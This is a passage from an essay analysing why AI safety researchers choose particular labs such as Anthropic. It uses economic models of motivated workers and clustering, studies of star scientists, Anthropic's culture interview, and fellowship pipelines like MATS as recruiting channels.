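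Location probably matters mostly because it rules some employers out. According to Fortune, Anthropic has offices in London, Zurich and Dublin, among other cities, and has been opening more in Europe and Asia. A DeepMind researcher who wants to stay in London can consider Anthropic if its London office has a suitable job. But the evidence here doesn't show that new offices have drawn safety researchers in particular.

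### Pay and purpose in Besley and Ghatak's model

When someone joins a very well-paying company that says it exists to make AI safe, it is hard to tell whether pay or purpose mattered more to them. To find out, we would need to know how much pay people give up to work for a purpose they share.

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) developed a theory of how a shared purpose affects pay and effort. They focused mainly on schools, nonprofits and public services, but thought similar matching of workers to employers could matter in for-profit companies with a social purpose.

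In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that can succeed or fail. The worker chooses effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2, so each extra bit lowers it more than the last. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage *w* and adds a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. Success is worth *π* to the employer. It is also worth *θ* to the worker, on top of any money, and *θ* is larger when the two care about the same mission.

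The worker's expected payoff is *w* + *e*(*b* + *θ*) − *e*²/2. It is highest when

*e* = *b* + *θ*

A unit of motivation therefore produces as much effort as a unit of bonus, and the employer gets it for free. The employer's expected return is (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *θ*) − *w*. If the worker has poor alternatives, the bonus that maximises this is

*b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2

or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does. As long as the bonus is above zero, effort comes to (*π* + *θ*)/2. Greater motivation means a smaller bonus and more effort.

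Workers with good alternatives are different. If they could get a payoff of *u* elsewhere, and *u* is high enough, the employer has to raise the bonus to match it:

*b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − *θ*

Effort is then √(2(*u* − *w*)), which does not depend on *θ*. The table gives an example in which success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the fixed wage is zero.

| Worker's alternatives | Motivation (*θ*) | Bonus (*b*) | Effort (*e*) | Employer's expected return |
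|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Good (*u* = 0.125) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Good (*u* = 0.125) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Safety researchers at frontier labs surely have good alternatives, so the model predicts that a shared mission makes them cheaper to employ, but not that it makes them work harder.

The size of the discount is less clear. In the model it is a fixed amount. If working on safety is worth $100,000 a year to someone, that is half of a $200,000 salary but only 5% of a $2 million one, so purpose should matter relatively little to the best-paid people. But the model also assumes that people value every extra dollar equally. Someone who already has several million dollars may give up the next million easily, so purpose may matter more to them.

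The discount also depends on who makes the competing offer. Besley and Ghatak assume that the competing employer can offer only money. If two labs both appeal to a researcher's sense of purpose, they can bid against each other until the discount disappears. Anthropic could therefore be full of motivated people and still pay as much as its rivals.

Evidence from American hospitals fits the model reasonably well. Besley and Ghatak cite studies showing that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do. As competition increased, nonprofit hospitals began to tie top managers' pay more closely to economic performance, as we would expect if the managers' outside offers had improved.

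In Besley and Ghatak's model, a set of matches is stable if no employer and worker could both do better by leaving their present partners for each other. They prove that in every stable set, workers end up with employers who share their mission. This is the theoretical case for expecting sorting, but it assumes that everyone can see what everyone else cares about and that nobody has to spend time searching.

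It also matters whether the mission can change. Besley and Ghatak point out that an employer who might abandon its mission after hiring will struggle to recruit motivated workers, and suggest that a board of trustees could protect the mission. Anthropic has a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay understood that the Trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024, but that a supermajority of voting shareholders could amend the arrangement. A workforce that believes in the mission also offers some protection, since Besley and Ghatak expect organisations whose workers share their mission to be harder to change. This would also make the mission harder to correct if it turned out to be mistaken.

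### Biologists, freelancers and data-entry workers

In a 2004 study, Stern tested whether scientists accept lower salaries in exchange for scientific freedom by comparing different job offers to the same person. Comparing salaries between companies could be misleading, because companies that let their scientists publish may also hire better scientists, who would earn more anywhere. Postdoctoral biologists often had several offers, and the ones that gave them more scope to do science tended to pay less, even among jobs outside universities. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, cites Stern's study as evidence that employers can save on wages by catering to scientists' tastes.

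Of the people in these studies, Stern's biologists are the most like safety researchers, because they were highly trained and making real career decisions. If safety researchers are like them, DeepMind's tougher review of publications should lead it to pay higher salaries or lose staff. But publishing also builds a reputation that can lead to better jobs later, so some of the pay the biologists gave up may have been an investment in their careers. Safety researchers who want to publish could have the same motive.

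Burbano tested the effect of an employer's social purpose more directly. She recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces, told a random subset of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded what payment they would accept. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

The first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks usually take a few minutes and rarely pay more than a dollar. The message had only a marginal effect on the average worker, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. The second used Elance, a freelancing site where typical jobs were worth hundreds of dollars. Workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less on average, and the most qualified lowered their requests slightly more.

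Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggested that they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly, which even a selfish worker would value. Talented people may have responded to it for that reason, and not because they care more about doing good. A lab's reputation for caution could likewise attract people who have no strong views on AI risk but expect a cautious company to keep its word about their pay and working conditions.

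For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real company to hire data-entry workers. They advertised in 12 American cities, and more than 1,100 job seekers took part. They varied the wage between $11 and $15 an hour, and how much they told people about the company's social work. Raising the wage from $11 to $15 increased applications by about 32%, while the social message increased them by about 24%.

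The message also changed who applied. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that the people it attracted worked faster and more accurately, enough to lower the cost per unit of output by roughly 25%. Purpose and pay worked better together than separately, so a company that wants good recruits has reason to offer both, as the frontier labs now do.

An appeal to purpose can also backfire. Hedblom and colleagues mention a related experiment by List and Momeni (2017), who found that social-responsibility messages led some workers to misbehave. One possible reason is moral licensing, where people who feel they have already done something good allow themselves to behave worse. Applying this to AI researchers would be a stretch, but it undermines the assumption that working for a good cause always makes people behave well.

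These online experiments show that purpose can affect which job people choose, and because they assigned the messages at random, they are stronger evidence than anyone's farewell post. But their percentages are of little use for estimating the effect at frontier labs. Accepting lower pay for a few hours of data entry is a small sacrifice compared with giving up years of salary and equity. The workers also knew almost nothing about the employer before they read the message. A safety researcher may have followed Anthropic for years and know several people there, so one more statement about its mission is unlikely to change their mind.

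### Anthropic's culture interview

Employers also do some of the sorting. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, which Daniela Amodei says has existed since the company's first day. Interviewers need at least 30 days at the company and several stages of training, according to the blog post *Mission as Management*, which draws on a profile in Time. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends a third to 40% of his time on culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

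Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic asked one job applicant to imagine that it had given up building AI because of the dangers, which made its stock worthless, and to describe their reaction. Other applicants remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety. A former employee said Anthropic suggests the questions but does not fully script them, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question had not always been part of the process, though posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest it was in use by 2025. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

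Everyone can guess the right answer to the stock interview question, which makes it a weaker test. The interview section of Anthropic's careers page uses the word "mission" six times, and candidates have discussed the question openly on Blind. They also have a lot of money at stake. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, and the head of one preparation company told Bloomberg that this made sense if it raised a salary by $200,000.

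Rehearsal could make an interview useless for identifying candidates who are sincerely committed to the mission. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are committed, and 45 of them pass the interview, along with 30 of the others. Then 60% of those who pass are committed. If coaching raises the number of others who pass from 30 to 45, the figure falls to 50%, the same as among all the candidates.

Asking candidates how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero might screen out honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. But a person can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still think the company made the right decision. Marking that answer down favors candidates who are willing to say what the company wants to hear.

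Other parts of the process may work better. Candidates also have to describe how they handled a moral quandary. They can rehearse this answer too, but it is harder to invent convincing details about something that never happened. Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, which would put off people who mainly want money only if its offers were lower than its rivals'. The stock question could also work by discouraging people from applying, much as Hedblom and colleagues' advertisements changed who applied. Even recruits who rehearsed their answers have heard that the company might one day put other priorities ahead of the value of their shares.

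The best evidence of conviction is a real sacrifice, which interviewers can seldom observe. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over AI safety in September 2026, told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). A company whose interviews reliably identified people like him would be filled with employees prepared to resign over its decisions.

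## How a strong safety team attracts more researchers

John Schulman said that one reason he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic was the people he would work with. If many safety researchers choose employers that way, each one who joins a lab makes it slightly more attractive to the next. This effect, which economists call increasing returns, could turn a small early lead into a very large one, even if the leading lab is no better than its rivals in any other respect.

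### Arthur's model of firms choosing a location

Arthur (1989), in *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters*, asked when an industry ends up in a single place. In his model, firms enter one at a time, in random order, and each picks a region based on how well it suits that particular firm and how many other firms are already there. Rauch (1993), in *Does History Matter Only When It Matters Little?*, describes these firms as "purely myopic" because they respond to the number of firms already there and don't try to guess where later ones will settle.

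The outcome depends on whether the benefit of having neighbours has a ceiling. Arthur proved that if every extra firm makes a region more attractive, however many are already there, then with probability one a single region eventually ends up with all but a limited number of firms. Its lead grows until it outweighs almost any newcomer's preference for somewhere else, and each newcomer then adds to the lead. Which region this is depends partly on its natural attractions and partly on who comes first. If the first few firms happen to like a mediocre region, they can draw in others that would otherwise have gone somewhere better.

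If the benefit from neighbours has a ceiling, luck also decides whether the industry ends up in one region or several. Once several regions have grown enough to reach the ceiling, they all offer the same benefit from neighbours, so newcomers choose between them as if neighbours didn't matter, and the industry stays divided. But if one region gets far enough ahead before the others have grown, it can still end up with the whole industry.

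### Two labs competing for recruits

A simplified version shows how this could work for safety researchers. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Researchers enter the field one at a time and choose between lab A and lab B. The probability that the next one chooses A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* + *c* × lead)))

where the lead is the number of safety researchers at A minus the number at B. A's advantage in quality, *d*, is 0.5, and the pull of each extra colleague, *c*, is 0.05. The randomness stands for everything else that affects people's choices, such as a partner's job in London.

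A's lead rises or falls by one with each recruit, so it is a random walk. The standard gambler's ruin calculation then gives the probability that A eventually attracts almost everyone.

| A's lead | Chance that the next recruit picks A | Chance that A eventually dominates |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 38% | 1% |
| −15 | 44% | 13% |
| −10 | 50% | 50% |
| −5 | 56% | 87% |
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | over 99.9% |
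| 40 | 92% | over 99.9% |

If both labs start with nobody, A fails to dominate about once in 80 times. But ten extra colleagues at B are worth 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, which cancels A's advantage in quality. If a group of 15 researchers moves to B together before anyone else has chosen, A's chance of dominating falls to 13%. B will then probably end up with nearly everyone, although A is still better in every respect except its staff.

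Early moves matter most because a few people can still change which lab is ahead. If A's lead shrinks from 40 to 35, its chance of getting the next recruit falls only from 92% to 90%. Reducing its lead by five at the beginning lowers its chance of ever dominating from 99% to 87%.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a team, the kind of early event that could decide which lab attracts the most safety researchers. The example fits only loosely, since many of the founders were not safety researchers in the narrow sense and OpenAI still had other researchers when they left.

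### Ceilings and crowding

Having more colleagues probably makes a lab more attractive only up to a point. A new interpretability researcher can talk regularly to perhaps a dozen people, so the fortieth colleague is worth less to them than the fourth. Beyond some point, extra colleagues could even make a lab less attractive, because they compete for experienced mentors, compute and good problems.

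The illustration can include both possibilities. In one case, colleagues stop adding to a lab's appeal once it has 40 safety researchers. In the other, each researcher beyond 40 puts recruits off as much as each of the first 40 attracted them. To leave out chance, the next table divides each recruit between the labs according to the probabilities.

| Effect of colleagues | A and B after 100 recruits | A and B after 200 recruits |
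|---|---|---|
| None (quality only) | 62 and 38 | 124 and 76 |
| Unlimited pull | 82 and 18 | 181 and 19 |
| Pull stops growing at 40 people | 77 and 23 | 146 and 54 |
| Crowding beyond 40 people | 69 and 31 | 106 and 94 |

If the pull of colleagues has no limit, B gets fewer than one of the second hundred recruits. If the pull stops increasing at 40 people, B keeps growing slowly until it also has 40. After that, the labs are equally attractive as places to find colleagues, and A gets 62% of recruits because of its quality.

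Crowding brings the labs closer in size. When A has 60 people, it is 20 over its capacity of 40. Those 20 cancel out 20 of the first 40, so its team attracts recruits no better than a team of 20 would. Eventually A's lead settles at around 10 people, where its extra crowding cancels its advantage in quality, and both labs keep growing without either taking over.

After 100 recruits, though, a ceiling makes little difference: the split is 77 to 23 with a ceiling and 82 to 18 without one. It would be hard to tell from those choices alone whether A was on its way to a monopoly.

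A real lab's capacity can grow, because the company can buy more compute and junior researchers become mentors after a few years. Anthropic has been more than doubling its staff every year and may be able to put off crowding for a long time. But a safety team can be short of compute even at a company that owns an enormous amount, if most of it goes to other work.

The illustration with a ceiling never produces a monopoly, because somebody always has a strong enough reason to choose B. In Arthur's model, a monopoly can form even with a ceiling, but only if no newcomer likes the smaller place enough to give up the neighbours at the larger one. That condition seems unlikely to hold for safety researchers, since some won't leave London, some want to publish freely, and some distrust Anthropic or want to work where there are fewer people like them.

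### Schelling's tipping model

Firms in Arthur's model want as many neighbours as possible and never move once they have chosen a location. The economist Thomas Schelling assumed much milder preferences in his tipping model, which he developed around 1970 to explain why neighbourhoods become racially segregated. In his model, people are happy to live in a mixed area unless they are too heavily outnumbered, in which case they move. Each move changes the mix for those who remain, so more of them may leave. Areas can end up almost completely separated even though hardly anyone wanted that.

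A lab could tip in the same way. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 20 of whom worry about AI risk. One of the 20 would stay even as the only worried person there. Another would stay only if there were at least two, counting themselves, another only if there were at least three, and so on up to someone who would stay only if there were all 20. At first everyone is content. Then the person who wanted at least five leaves to be nearer their family, and the lab replaces them with someone who isn't worried.

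Now there are 19, so the person who wanted 20 leaves. That makes 18, so the person who wanted 19 leaves too, and this continues until four people are left. Sixteen have gone, all but one because too few colleagues shared their view, even though nobody wanted more than a fifth of the staff to share it. If the person who wanted 20 had been content with 19, only the first person would have left.

Arthur's model depends on the size of the safety team, while Schelling's depends on the share of staff who care about safety. At a fast-growing company, the first can rise while the second falls. If a lab's safety team grows from 40 to 80 while its total staff grows from 2,000 to 5,000, the lab becomes more attractive to someone who wants many colleagues in their field, but less attractive to someone who doesn't want to feel outnumbered.

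### Why a lead may not last

Rauch doubted that early accidents keep industries in bad locations for long. Whole clusters of firms have left for cheaper places. During the 1980s Taiwan replaced Europe and Japan as the world's main exporter of bicycles, and by the early 1990s China had become the second-largest exporter. American manufacturing moved from the old cities of the Northeast and Midwest to the South and West.

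He still thought that history could slow such moves, because each firm would rather let the others go first. His argument also applies to research teams. Suppose that working at an established lab is worth 20 a year to each of its 20 researchers. A new lab would be worth only 5 to each of them in the first year, during setup, but 25 a year after that. If they all move, each loses 15 in the first year and gains 5 in every later year, so the gains outweigh the loss within a few years.

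But someone who waits a year avoids the loss of 15 and gives up only 1. The lab they then join is worth 24 to them in their first year there, because only 19 people have built it up, and 25 afterwards. If everyone reasons like this, nobody moves.

Rauch assumed that the old site would be just as productive after other firms had left, since knowledge about how to operate there would remain. This assumption fits a research team less well, because the team's main asset is its people. A researcher who expects all 19 colleagues to leave has little reason to stay on alone for a year. The fear of leaving first therefore helps an established lab keep its researchers mainly when they don't know what their colleagues are planning.

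Developers of industrial parks reduce this problem by charging the first firms less for land. Start-ups do something similar by giving their first employees large amounts of equity. Anthropic's founders solved it more simply by leaving together.

A cluster can also disperse gradually. *How Industries Migrate When Agglomeration Economies Are Important* (1996) models firms that gather in one place because it supports a wide variety of local suppliers. When a better location appears, the firms that buy least from those suppliers move first. If safety teams work the same way, the first to leave a dominant lab would be people who can do their research with few colleagues and little compute, such as theorists. Large experimental teams would leave last, if at all.

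### What happens after a star arrives

These models assume that good colleagues attract recruits. The best test of this comes from academic biology. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) studied evolutionary biologists at 140 universities in the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2008. It defined a star as a scientist whose output of papers, weighted by citations, was above the 90th percentile in the field. It compared the 106 departments that hired a first star, before and after the hire, with departments that had not yet hired one or never did.

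After a star arrived, the department's output per scientist rose by about 46%, not counting the star's own work. Most of the increase came from better recruits. The average quality of scientists who joined afterwards, judged by their earlier publications, rose by 64%. Scientists already in the department did not become more productive on average.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the effect on recruits with a model that, for a single research topic, comes down to

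quality of the *j*th recruit = *a*(1 + *s*)*K* − *bj*

Here *K* is the work that the department's scientists have already produced, and *s* is the star's work as a fraction of *K*. The constant *a* measures how strongly good scientists attract others, and *b* measures how quickly quality falls as the department goes further down its list of applicants. Hiring a star raises the quality of every later recruit by *asK*. On average, a star's past work equaled 29% of the department's total.

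A star is a smaller fraction of an already strong department, so the proportional gain should be smaller there. The data roughly fit this, with the gains mostly at lower-ranked departments. In the top 25 departments, output per scientist didn't rise after a star arrived, and the evidence of better recruits was weak. If AI labs are similar, another famous hire would help recruiting less at Anthropic than at a company with a small safety team, such as Meta.

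Stars also attracted people in their own area most strongly. Among recruits whose work cited the star, average quality rose by 417%, compared with 53% among other recruits. The first figure is so large partly because it starts from a very low base, and the two gains were similar in absolute terms.

Stars may not have caused these improvements. A department that has just received a large donation might use it to hire both a star and other good people. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that departments were already improving before the star came. They also found no change in developmental biology at the same universities, which should have improved too if the whole university had received extra money. Accounting for grants from the National Science Foundation made little difference to the results. They still regard their results as only suggestive. A star may also have negotiated jobs for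 particular people, which would improve recruitment without making the department more attractive to other researchers.

The study is also stronger evidence about the quality of the researchers a star attracts than about their number. Departments hired only 2.8% more people in the three years after a star's arrival than in the three years before. University departments have few vacancies, while frontier labs have been hiring as fast as they can. A star at a lab could therefore increase the number of recruits as well as their quality, but this study can't show whether that happens.

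The pull of stars hasn't led to anything like a monopoly in evolutionary biology either. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2013), in *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, found that the top fifth of departments produced about 75% of the field's citation-weighted output in 1980 and about 60% in 2000. Over the same period, the top scientists produced a growing share of the output but spread out across more departments, which fits a ceiling or crowding better than unlimited increasing returns.

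### Do good colleagues make each other more productive?

A star may attract better recruits without improving anybody's work, since the recruits might have done equally well in other departments. Agrawal and colleagues think their findings fit this interpretation better than one in which stars increase the total amount of good research.

Fabian Waldinger tested the effect on colleagues by studying people who had worked beside the many distinguished scientists dismissed by the Nazi government in Germany. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he found no evidence in 2012 that losing these scientists made the colleagues left behind in their departments less productive. In 2016 he found that the dismissals had nevertheless greatly reduced the departments' total output, because it became harder to recruit other successful scientists. The German departments seem to have lost mainly the ability to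 attract good people, which is also what the North American departments gained.

Colleagues may matter more now than in the 1930s, when science relied less on teams. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 more recent life scientists, all eminent, who died suddenly while still active. It compared the coauthors in 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. The coauthors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

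The fall was larger, at about 12%, for coauthors who worked on the topics most similar to the star's, but no larger for those who had worked at the same institution. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, and that ideas spread more easily between people with similar interests than between people in the same building. They are cautious about the result for coauthors at the same institution, because a university that loses a star may give its remaining scientists extra help.

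Similar interests also mattered in evolutionary biology. Existing staff as a whole gained nothing from a star's arrival, but the 9% whose work had cited the star nearly doubled their output, apparently in large part by writing papers with the star. The others may have become slightly less productive, perhaps because the department moved money and vacancies into the star's area, although the decline could be due to chance.

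Other studies find clearer benefits from being close together. Enrico Moretti found that American inventors produce more patents when they work in cities with larger clusters of inventors in their field. But each cluster contains many employers, so his result applies more to moving to San Francisco than to choosing Anthropic over OpenAI once you are there. In a 2009 study of a retail company, he and Alexandre Mas found that employees worked faster when a fast worker arrived, but only if the fast worker could see them. They attributed this to social pressure, which is different from learning from a good colleague.

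Working at the same company may matter more to safety researchers at frontier labs than working at the same university does to academic biologists. Biologists publish their results, so a scientist in Toronto can learn from a star in Boston. A lab's researchers also work with unreleased models, internal tools and unpublished findings, which they can discuss in detail only with colleagues.

Star scientists can also discourage others from working in their area. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the research areas of 452 eminent scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to similar areas, while the number by other researchers rose by about 9%. Within five years, the other researchers' additional papers had made up for the whole decline. These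 papers were especially likely to be highly cited, and more of them drew on work from outside the area.

Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars, even though the stars had not generally been blocking them by controlling grants or journals. A safety team led by a famous researcher could have the same problem, attracting people who want to extend the leader's approach and putting off those who think it is wrong. This is another reason a lab's pull might weaken as it grows, and adding compute or mentors would not fix it.

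### Separating increasing returns from quality

In the illustration with unlimited pull, lab A has 40 people and lab B has 15 after 55 recruits. McAleese's estimates happen to match, with 40 safety researchers at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. The match isn't evidence of increasing returns, because the result would have been the same if 73% of recruits had preferred A from the beginning, regardless of who already worked there.

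If Anthropic simply has a lasting advantage in quality, the share of researchers who choose it over a given rival should stay roughly constant as its lead grows, whereas if colleagues attract colleagues, the share should rise, as it does from 62% to 92% in the illustration. The best data for distinguishing these explanations would come from people who had offers from both companies at the same time, since their choices don't depend on how many vacancies each company had.

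Even a rising share would not be conclusive, because while Anthropic grew, its models also improved, its equity became far more valuable, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. A better test would be a case where someone joined or left a lab for reasons unrelated to the lab's quality. Jan Leike's move to Anthropic in 2024 doesn't qualify, since he left OpenAI as the company was breaking up his team. Schulman's departure from Anthropic after five months might be more useful if his reasons turned out to be personal. In that case, if researchers attract others with similar interests, those who shared his should have become less keen to join Anthropic, though one departure could never establish much.

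The research topics of later recruits could also help show why they joined. A better reputation or higher pay should attract safety researchers of every kind. If recruits come for the colleagues, a well-known interpretability researcher who joins a lab should have a stronger pull on other interpretability researchers than on people who test models for dangerous abilities. The biology stars likewise had their strongest effect on people in their own area. Staff pages and publication records might be enough to check this at several labs, although the numbers would be small.

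No published study seems to have run any of these tests on AI labs. SignalFire's and Zeki's figures can't replace such a study because they don't account for who was already at a company when someone joined. The reasons Dario Amodei and Schulman gave for their own moves are a little more helpful. They suggest that good colleagues attract recruits, but not that this attraction keeps growing as the team does.

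There is even less evidence about whether safety researchers do better work in a stronger team. Comparing their publications before and after a move would be misleading because labs have different rules on publishing.

Anthropic and its rivals could answer some of these questions from their own recruiting records, which should show who turned down an offer and often where they went instead. They have little reason to publish these records, because a company losing candidates would not want to advertise it, and one winning them would prefer people to think its quality was the reason.

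## Fellowships, mentors and referrals as recruiting channels

A lab with many safety researchers can train many newcomers, and if it hires the ones it trains, its lead over other labs grows. Much of this training happens in fellowships, which pay people to spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor. Many of the mentors work at frontier labs.

The best-known fellowship is MATS, an independent nonprofit programme that began in late 2021. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's cohort as the programme's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Anthropic's own fellowship started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and the company says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

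### From a first course to a job offer

Someone new to the field might start with an introductory course from BlueDot, a training organisation, and then attend ARENA, a four-to-five-week London bootcamp that teaches engineers the technical skills for alignment work. Lab employees influence people at this stage mainly through their writing. Anthropic, for example, publishes a list of recommended research directions, and a newcomer who picks a first project from it will have relevant experience when they apply to work with an Anthropic mentor.

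The next step is a selective fellowship. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or 5.5%, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS data. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimated acceptance rate of 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, the host said that applicants in practice needed some research output to get in.

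MATS favoured experience close to its mentors' topics. For its largest track, which covers experimental work, a language model graded the applications, and research skill made up half of the total score. MATS kept the full research score if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, but multiplied it by 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant with a research score of 80 out of 100 would lose 16 points from their total if their experience was distant. About 600 people got through this stage, and the mentors then ranked those who had applied to them.

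Applicants to the "Anthropic stream" at MATS send one application to 11 Anthropic mentors, including Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Nicholas Carlini, according to the MATS website. In summer 2026, a similar group of mentors included people from other organisations. Anthropic ran the opening session, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some of them before choosing, and the person who had pitched a project usually became its main mentor and had the final say on important decisions. Projects in Anthropic's own programme must fit the company's research priorities.

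These arrangements make sense for the fellows, who get a well-chosen problem and a mentor who cares about it. But each fellow also spends months becoming an expert in something Anthropic wants done, and that expertise is more useful to Anthropic than to a lab with different priorities, even if nobody intended this.

The project often leads to a joint paper. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, for example, wrote one with Carlini and other researchers about AI agents that find and exploit flaws in blockchain contracts. According to Anthropic, Carlini and Alwin Peng were their mentors. A paper like this lets any employer judge the fellow's work, so it can help the fellow get a job elsewhere. But only the mentors know how much of the work the fellow did, how quickly they worked and how they coped when an experiment failed.

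Mentors can recommend fellows to employers. In a 2025 survey, 21 of the 123 MATS alumni who responded said a reference from their mentor was one of the ways the programme had helped them, and 24 mentioned professional connections. More mentioned research skills (32) and a stronger CV (30). Alumni with good jobs may have been keener to respond.

References also matter at the start of the process. MATS contacts some applicants' references, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes a reference check at the first stage of Anthropic's selection. An applicant who has worked with someone the mentors know therefore has an advantage before the fellowship begins.

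Finally, the lab may offer the fellow a job. A recommendation from a mentor at the same lab is especially useful, because the hiring manager can ask the mentor about the candidate in detail. The fellow also knows the team and its methods. To join another lab, they would have to start again with people who had never seen them work.

### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full time on safety. That would be at least 70 people if all 200 fellows had finished the programme. Some were probably still in it, but even if only 150 had finished, more than 50 would have joined. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time safety researchers in September 2025. Either the safety teams have grown a great deal since then or his estimate was too low. Either way, the fellowship seems to be one of the main routes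 into safety work at Anthropic.

In a job advertisement for the fellowship, Anthropic said that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. If this range covers the same cohorts as the 35% figure, fellows accepted at least 70% of the offers, because at most half of the fellows received one.

It is hard to tell how much the fellowship itself contributed to this. Anthropic looks for fellows interested in a full-time role, so many of them may have wanted to work there already. The pay might also attract people who prefer labs. Fellows get $3,850 a week, compared with $1,250 at MATS, although MATS also covers housing and meals. But Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, which rules out some people who want to join.

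MATS could separate the mentors' influence from the fellows' existing preferences. Each group of mentors ranks its applicants, so MATS could compare fellows who narrowly got a place with Anthropic mentors to fellows who narrowly missed one and worked with other mentors. If those with Anthropic mentors joined Anthropic much more often, the mentors would be the likely reason. No such comparison seems to be public.

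Some careers show how strong the tie to a mentor can be. MATS features several former fellows in *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, though it chose them to advertise its programme. Nina Panickssery worked under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. She has since mentored several groups of fellows. Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger in 2022, when Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Treutlein started a PhD in Berkeley and has been at Anthropic since 2024.

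Two of Hubinger's other fellows instead lead research organisations. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research in London, which studies deceptive AI behaviour, and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. Joseph Bloom, whose mentor was Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

### Residencies and other programmes

In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced another route into the company, the Anthropic Residency. Larkin describes it as a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, with applications open until 22 November. It is too new to have results. It probably depends less on mentors because its residents already have established careers, but it too lets the company see people work before deciding whether to hire them. An earlier Anthropic residency made this explicit by asking strong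 candidates to be willing to consider a full-time role afterwards.

Some Anthropic fellowships are not for safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two four-month programmes in which scientists, philosophers and other scholars help Claude reason better about hard problems in their fields. These fellows earn $100,000 to $167,000, while a safety fellow would earn about $65,000 over four months at the advertised weekly rate. Counting all of Anthropic's fellows as safety recruits would overstate how many safety researchers it trains.

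OpenAI used mentoring to recruit well before Anthropic did. When it announced a six-month residency starting in April 2022, OpenAI said its earlier Scholars and Fellows programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires over three years, one in six of its technical staff. These programmes taught AI in general, so the figures don't show how many safety researchers OpenAI gained, but they show that a lab can recruit a large part of its technical staff this way.

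Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute all provide mentors for MATS. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 fellows. None of the three seems to have a published figure comparable to Anthropic's 35% for how many fellows it has hired for safety work, so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic is unusually good at hiring the people it mentors or just more open about it.

Independent groups run several other fellowships. Astra is a five-month programme in Berkeley for people moving into AI safety or founding organisations. LASR Labs in London puts small teams on a research project for 13 weeks. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts 10 weeks and also covers AI governance. MATS has added a residency that pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own projects for 6 to 24 months. The residency is a serious alternative to a lab job for someone who wants independence,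 but MATS takes at most 30 residents a year.

### Where MATS alumni go

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) presents a survey of alumni, and the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers one group of fellows.

| Alumni | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| First four programmes, 2024 survey | 78% of 72 respondents worked on alignment or control (utilistrutil) | More than half of the alumni did not respond |
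| Spring 2024 extension, 36 fellows | 61% worked full time on AI safety within five months (*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*) | Numbers at each employer |
| Everyone who finished before 2025 | 80% worked on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded an active organisation (MATS) | Numbers at each employer |

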